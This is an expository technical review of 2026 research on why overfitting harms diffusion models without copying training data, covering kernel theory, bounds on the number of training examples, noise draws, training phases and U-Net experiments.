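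## Overfitting that harms the score without copying the data (2026)

A network overfits once it trains past the minimum of its test loss, but it starts to reproduce its training data only later. Between July and September 2026, three groups worked out what the network learns between these two points, and why overfitting does more damage in diffusion models than in ordinary regression.

### Benign overfitting in regression

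In regression, a model learns to predict labels from inputs, and the labels usually contain random errors. Classical statistics suggests that a model that fits every training label exactly, errors included, will predict badly on new inputs. Large neural networks often fit every label and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues review how this works for kernel methods, which describe very wide networks in the lazy regime. The kernel h(x·x′/d) determines how much fitting the label at x′ changes the prediction at x. In high dimensions, two independent inputs are nearly perpendicular, so x·x′/d is about 1/√d, and h is almost linear at that scale. The curved part of h matters only when the two inputs coincide. The fitted function therefore has a linear part, which follows the trend, and a narrow spike at each training input, which fits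 the rest of that label. New inputs fall outside the spikes, so their predictions come from the linear part, which predicts as well as a regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

### Why denoising is different

Denoising is a regression with the noise z as its label, but training averages over all noise draws. The model therefore has to be right throughout a cloud of points around each example. A simplified version of the calculation by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues shows the consequence. Near training example i, let the learned score times √Δ be −wx + bᵢ, where the number w is the same everywhere and the offset bᵢ acts only near that example. At the noised point x = e^(−t) aᵢ + √Δ z, the error is

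(bᵢ − w e^(−t) aᵢ) + (1 − w√Δ) z.

Without offsets, and for data with variance 1 in every direction, the best choice is w = √Δ. This gives the true score, −x, and a loss of e^(−2t) per coordinate. With offsets, both brackets can vanish, which makes the training loss zero. The second bracket requires w = 1/√Δ, and the first then requires bᵢ = e^(−t) aᵢ/√Δ. Near example i the score is then (e^(−t) aᵢ − x)/Δ, which pulls towards that example exactly as the empirical score does. Everywhere else it is −x/Δ, the score of pure noise with variance Δ, instead of the true score −x.

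### A limit for every network

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that a version of this conflict holds for any network. They compare the learned score with the empirical score at noised training points, and with the true score at fresh noised points.

For a score chosen before seeing the data, the argument is that the squared distances from any point to two targets add up to at least half the squared distance between the targets. In the Gaussian example at t = 0.01, the mean squared difference between the two scores is 49.5 per coordinate, so the two errors add up to at least 24.75.

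A trained score depends on the training set, which gives it a way out at any single low noise level. It can follow the empirical score inside the clouds around the training examples and the true score everywhere else. The main theorem therefore adds up the errors over all diffusion times. If the learned score is close to the true one, Girsanov's theorem implies that its samples nearly follow the true distribution. If it is also close to the empirical score, the same samples must nearly follow the noised training set. When both accumulated errors are at most 1/32, Pinsker's inequality leaves a total variation distance of at most about 1/4 between the true distribution and the training set, both slightly noised. But the noised training set lies in n balls of radius about √(dΔ), and these contain almost none of the true distribution unless n is very large. The theorem requires

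n ≥ (8√(dΔ))^(−d*/2),

where d* is the intrinsic dimension of the data and Δ belongs to the smallest diffusion time that training covers.

The bound is exponential in d*, but it restricts n only at very low noise. Farghly and colleagues mention 10^(−3) and 10^(−5) as common choices for the smallest time. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the bracket at 10^(−5) is 1.98, so the theorem places no condition on n. At 10^(−7), it requires about 10 million examples if d* = 20. If training covers all times down to zero, no finite number of examples is enough. The limit of 1/32 is also strict, because it applies to the error summed over all coordinates.

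A linear model shows how denoising differs from regression. In regression with fewer examples than dimensions, many linear functions fit the labels exactly. The one with the smallest norm ignores the directions that the examples do not span, which adds little error if the data hardly vary there. In denoising, the noise varies in every direction, so there is only one best linear score. Along a direction in which the training set does not vary, the slope of this score is −1/Δ, or about −50 at t = 0.01, even if the true slope is −1.

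Farghly and colleagues tested the prediction on images by training U-Nets of different widths on part of CIFAR-10 until the training loss stopped falling. The narrowest networks produced poor images, wider ones produced good new images, and the widest produced near-exact copies of training images. As width increased, the test error fell and then rose, without a second descent. With early stopping, the test error no longer rose with width.

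They also find that the usual practice of training a single network for all noise levels acts as regularisation. A linear score constrained to be the same at every t behaves as if the noise variance were an average over the noise levels, which limits its slope at low noise. In a U-Net that was not given t, widening the range of noise levels used in training raised the training error at t = 0.1, while the test error there first fell and then rose.

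### From one noise draw to many

The offsets may also explain why the number of noise draws k matters. With k = 1, the offset bᵢ can cancel any error at its single point, so w can keep a good value. With more draws, the same offset has to fit several values of z, which pushes w towards 1/√Δ. Urfin and colleagues calculated the effect for the random-feature network at any finite k. At k = 1, overfitting is benign, since a very large network has a lower test loss than the best small one. Overfitting is already harmful at k = 2, and the test loss of very large networks keeps rising with k.

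The test loss still shows double descent, but the position of the peak depends on k. As the number of features p grows, the loss falls until p is about n, then rises to a peak at p = nk, where the pd trainable weights match the nkd numbers to be fitted. Beyond the peak it falls again, though for k of 2 or more it levels off above its first minimum, and this plateau is higher at lower noise. The peak moves to larger networks as k grows, and no finite network reaches it when k is unlimited. This explains why George and colleagues found a peak for k = 1 but none for unlimited noise draws, two results that had seemed to conflict.

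Urfin and colleagues split the error into bias, the distance between the true score and the average score learned from many training sets, and variance, the spread around that average. In regression, both shrink once a network is past the peak, but in denoising only the variance does. The bias starts to grow near p = n and keeps growing, because the average learned score approaches the average empirical score. The mechanism that makes overfitting benign in regression still operates. Among the functions that fit the nk noised points, training selects one that also predicts well for fresh noise on the same examples, and the best such function is the empirical score.

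The same pattern appeared in U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on grey CelebA faces with fixed noise draws. For 2,048 faces and k = 8, the peak was roughly where the number of parameters equalled nkd, about 17 million. The networks' bias also rose while their variance fell.

Training with more than one noise draw still helps when the network is stopped early. Image quality in these networks improved quickly as k grew and then levelled off. Their test loss also fell steadily with network size, without a peak.

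### Three phases of training

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues follow a kernel method throughout training, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. They train a separate model for each noise level, using gradient descent with very small steps. The data may have any covariance and several clusters, but must vary in a number of directions proportional to d. They measure the training time τ in units where a component with eigenvalue λ takes time 1/λ to learn.

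In the first phase, τ is of order d and the model learns the covariance, strongest directions first. The offsets grow more slowly. For data with variance 1, the linear part takes a time of about d and the offsets take about n/(Δc), where c is the amount by which the kernel exceeds its linear part for two noised versions of the same example. With d = 120, n = 240, t = 0.2 and the kernel function h(u) = u + u⁴/12, these times are about 120 and 43,000. Both are of order d in the limit, but the offsets take much longer when the kernel is weakly curved, because c is small. As the offsets grow, w overshoots its best value and the model loses the covariance it had learned.

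In the second phase, at training times such as d² or d³, the training loss goes to zero. The offsets have become bumps that reproduce the empirical score in the cloud around each training example, while at new inputs the learned score is that of pure noise. The test loss stays on a plateau of e^(−2t)/Δ per coordinate for data with variance 1. This plateau is harmless at high noise, where it is close to the true score's loss (0.157 compared with 0.135 at t = 1), but at low noise it is far higher (49.5 compared with 0.98 at t = 0.01).

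In the third phase, after training for longer than any fixed power of d, the model finally reaches the empirical score at new inputs too, and the test loss doubles. The pure-noise score ignores the clean data point, so it is wrong by that point's contribution. The empirical score adds an error of the same size because it points towards an unrelated training example.

| Training time τ | Training loss | Score at new inputs | Test loss at t = 0.2, variance 1 | Generated samples |
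|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order d | Falling | Linear, from the sample covariance | At best near 0.67 | Gaussian |
| Higher powers of d | Near 0 | Pure noise | 2.03 | Gaussian (proved up to about d^(7/6)) |
| Beyond every power of d | Near 0 | Empirical | 4.07 | Copies |

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues distinguish between overfitting, memorisation and failure to generalise. A model fails to generalise when its samples do not follow the true distribution. In the second phase, the model overfits and fails to generalise without memorising.

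### How generated samples miss the bumps

A bump acts only on inputs that have a sizeable overlap x·aᵢ/d with its training example. Generation starts from random noise, which is nearly perpendicular to all n examples. As long as the sample stays outside the bumps, the score acting on it is linear and keeps its distribution Gaussian. Samples from this distribution remain nearly perpendicular to every training example, so the sample never enters a bump. For d = 3,072, the typical overlap is about 0.018, which makes a term u⁵ in h some 500 million times smaller than at u = 1.

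Sampling with the exact empirical score also starts from noise, but it always ends at a training example because the exponential weights wᵢ contain x·aᵢ rather than x·aᵢ/d. For d = 3,072, this product typically has a magnitude of about 55, so the weights strongly favour some examples over others even when the sample is nearly perpendicular to them. The kernel model cannot reproduce this sensitivity until the third phase.

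The generated distribution is thus Gaussian even if the data form several clusters. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to d^(1+c) with c below 1/6, and expect it to hold for longer. They call this a kind of benign overfitting because the bumps do not affect the samples. That description is generous, since if training has reached the plateau at every noise level, the sampler uses −x/Δ throughout, which is the exact score for a dataset with a single point at zero. Every sample then ends at zero, the mean of the data, which is neither a copy of a training image nor a new image.

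### Copying after a time proportional to n

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying on faces begins after a number of steps proportional to n, whereas in the kernel theory it takes longer than any power of d. The difference is partly one of definition. The time n/(Δc) marks the start of overfitting and has the same form as the second training time of the random-feature network that Bonnaire and colleagues analysed. That network also seems to end on the plateau. At t = 0.01 and very large width, its squared score error is 2,450 per coordinate, exactly the error of −x/Δ. George and colleagues saw such networks copy, but they started each run from a noised training example, inside a bump.

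Definitions cannot explain the U-Net results, because Bonnaire and colleagues counted actual copies. The kernel is a more likely cause. An inner-product kernel compares whole images, whereas a convolutional network compares patches, and two unrelated patches are usually further from perpendicular than two unrelated images. The typical overlap is about 0.2 for 25 independent pixels and 0.03 for the 1,024 pixels of a whole face, so a path can run into a patch-sized bump by chance. The form of the model also matters in simpler cases. The Gaussian-mixture denoisers of Buchanan and colleagues kept an acceptable test loss until they began to copy. Such a denoiser can fit an example closely only by placing a centre on it, and its exponential weights then lead samples to that centre.

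The data may also contribute. Photographs vary mostly along a few strong directions, a case the theory excludes. If ten directions held nearly all the variance, typical overlaps would be about 0.3, and generated samples would often come close enough to a bump to be affected by it.

The two results could both be true, because Bonnaire and colleagues varied n at a fixed image size, while the theory describes how the copying time grows when n and d increase together. A copying time equal to n multiplied by a very fast-growing function of d would satisfy both. Measuring it at several image sizes would test this. The timing of the first copies relative to the losses remains unreconciled. In the theory, they appear long after the training loss vanishes, whereas in the U-Nets they appeared soon after the training and test losses separated.

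### Overfitted networks that generate new images

Some large networks do overfit for a long time with little copying, as in the run by Favero and colleagues with 16,384 CIFAR-10 images.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found overfitting in two standard families of image models, EDM (on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and EDM2 (on ImageNet). The gap between the errors on training and validation images grew with training time and network size, and was largest at intermediate noise. With enough training, the validation error began to rise.

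They then had the network predict the clean image from half-finished samples in one step. They used DINOv2, a separate vision network, to measure how similar each prediction was to its 20 nearest training images and 20 nearest validation images. As training went on, the predictions became more similar to both sets, but more so to the training images. Overfitting on the denoising task therefore did not make the samples less like unseen images.

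Predictions from half-finished samples also resembled both sets less than predictions from noised real images did. Generated paths therefore differ from the network's training inputs, as in the kernel theory, although longer training narrowed the difference. Kaiser and Kollmann did not count copies among the finished images, so their results show a bias towards the training set but not how many samples were new.

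### Marion and Wu's case for a new theory

In the position paper *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu argue that neither classical learning theory nor benign overfitting describes diffusion models well. They separate novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the match with the true distribution, because a model can achieve novelty alone by outputting noise or fidelity alone by copying its training data. They think the late onset of copying is enough to explain why big models do not copy, so they want researchers to ask what a model learns before copying begins.

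Their experiments support the distinction. They trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The FID was almost the same against training images as against test images, even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images. The gap between training and test FID therefore does not detect copying. Larger networks began to overfit sooner but also reached better fidelity, so the ratio of network size to data cannot predict both. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also improved fidelity, well before training had settled. Existing theory on learning rates describes only the end of training.

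Marion and Wu's case is weaker where they treat the question of copying as nearly settled. They define the memorisation time as the point where the test loss departs from the training loss, but kernel theory shows that this can happen long before any copying. A single time proportional to n also doesn't account for duplicated images, which Stable Diffusion copied despite its very large training set. Existing tools have also worked better than the paper suggests. Urfin and colleagues used random features and the standard bias-variance decomposition to predict where the test loss rises. Getting from the score to the samples is harder, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues have a theory for this only when the output is Gaussian.

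In a run with 2,048 images, Marion and Wu saw the FID improve, worsen and then improve again, against both training and test images, and this is still unexplained. Between the two improvements, the network had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the data. They tested whether the network learns different noise levels at different speeds, and found no pattern that would explain the effect. They did not see it on ImageNet. The second phase of the kernel theory also combines low training loss with poor samples, and the later improvement would fit the onset of copying, since copies match the data distribution well. No one has tested whether the U-Net passes through such a phase.
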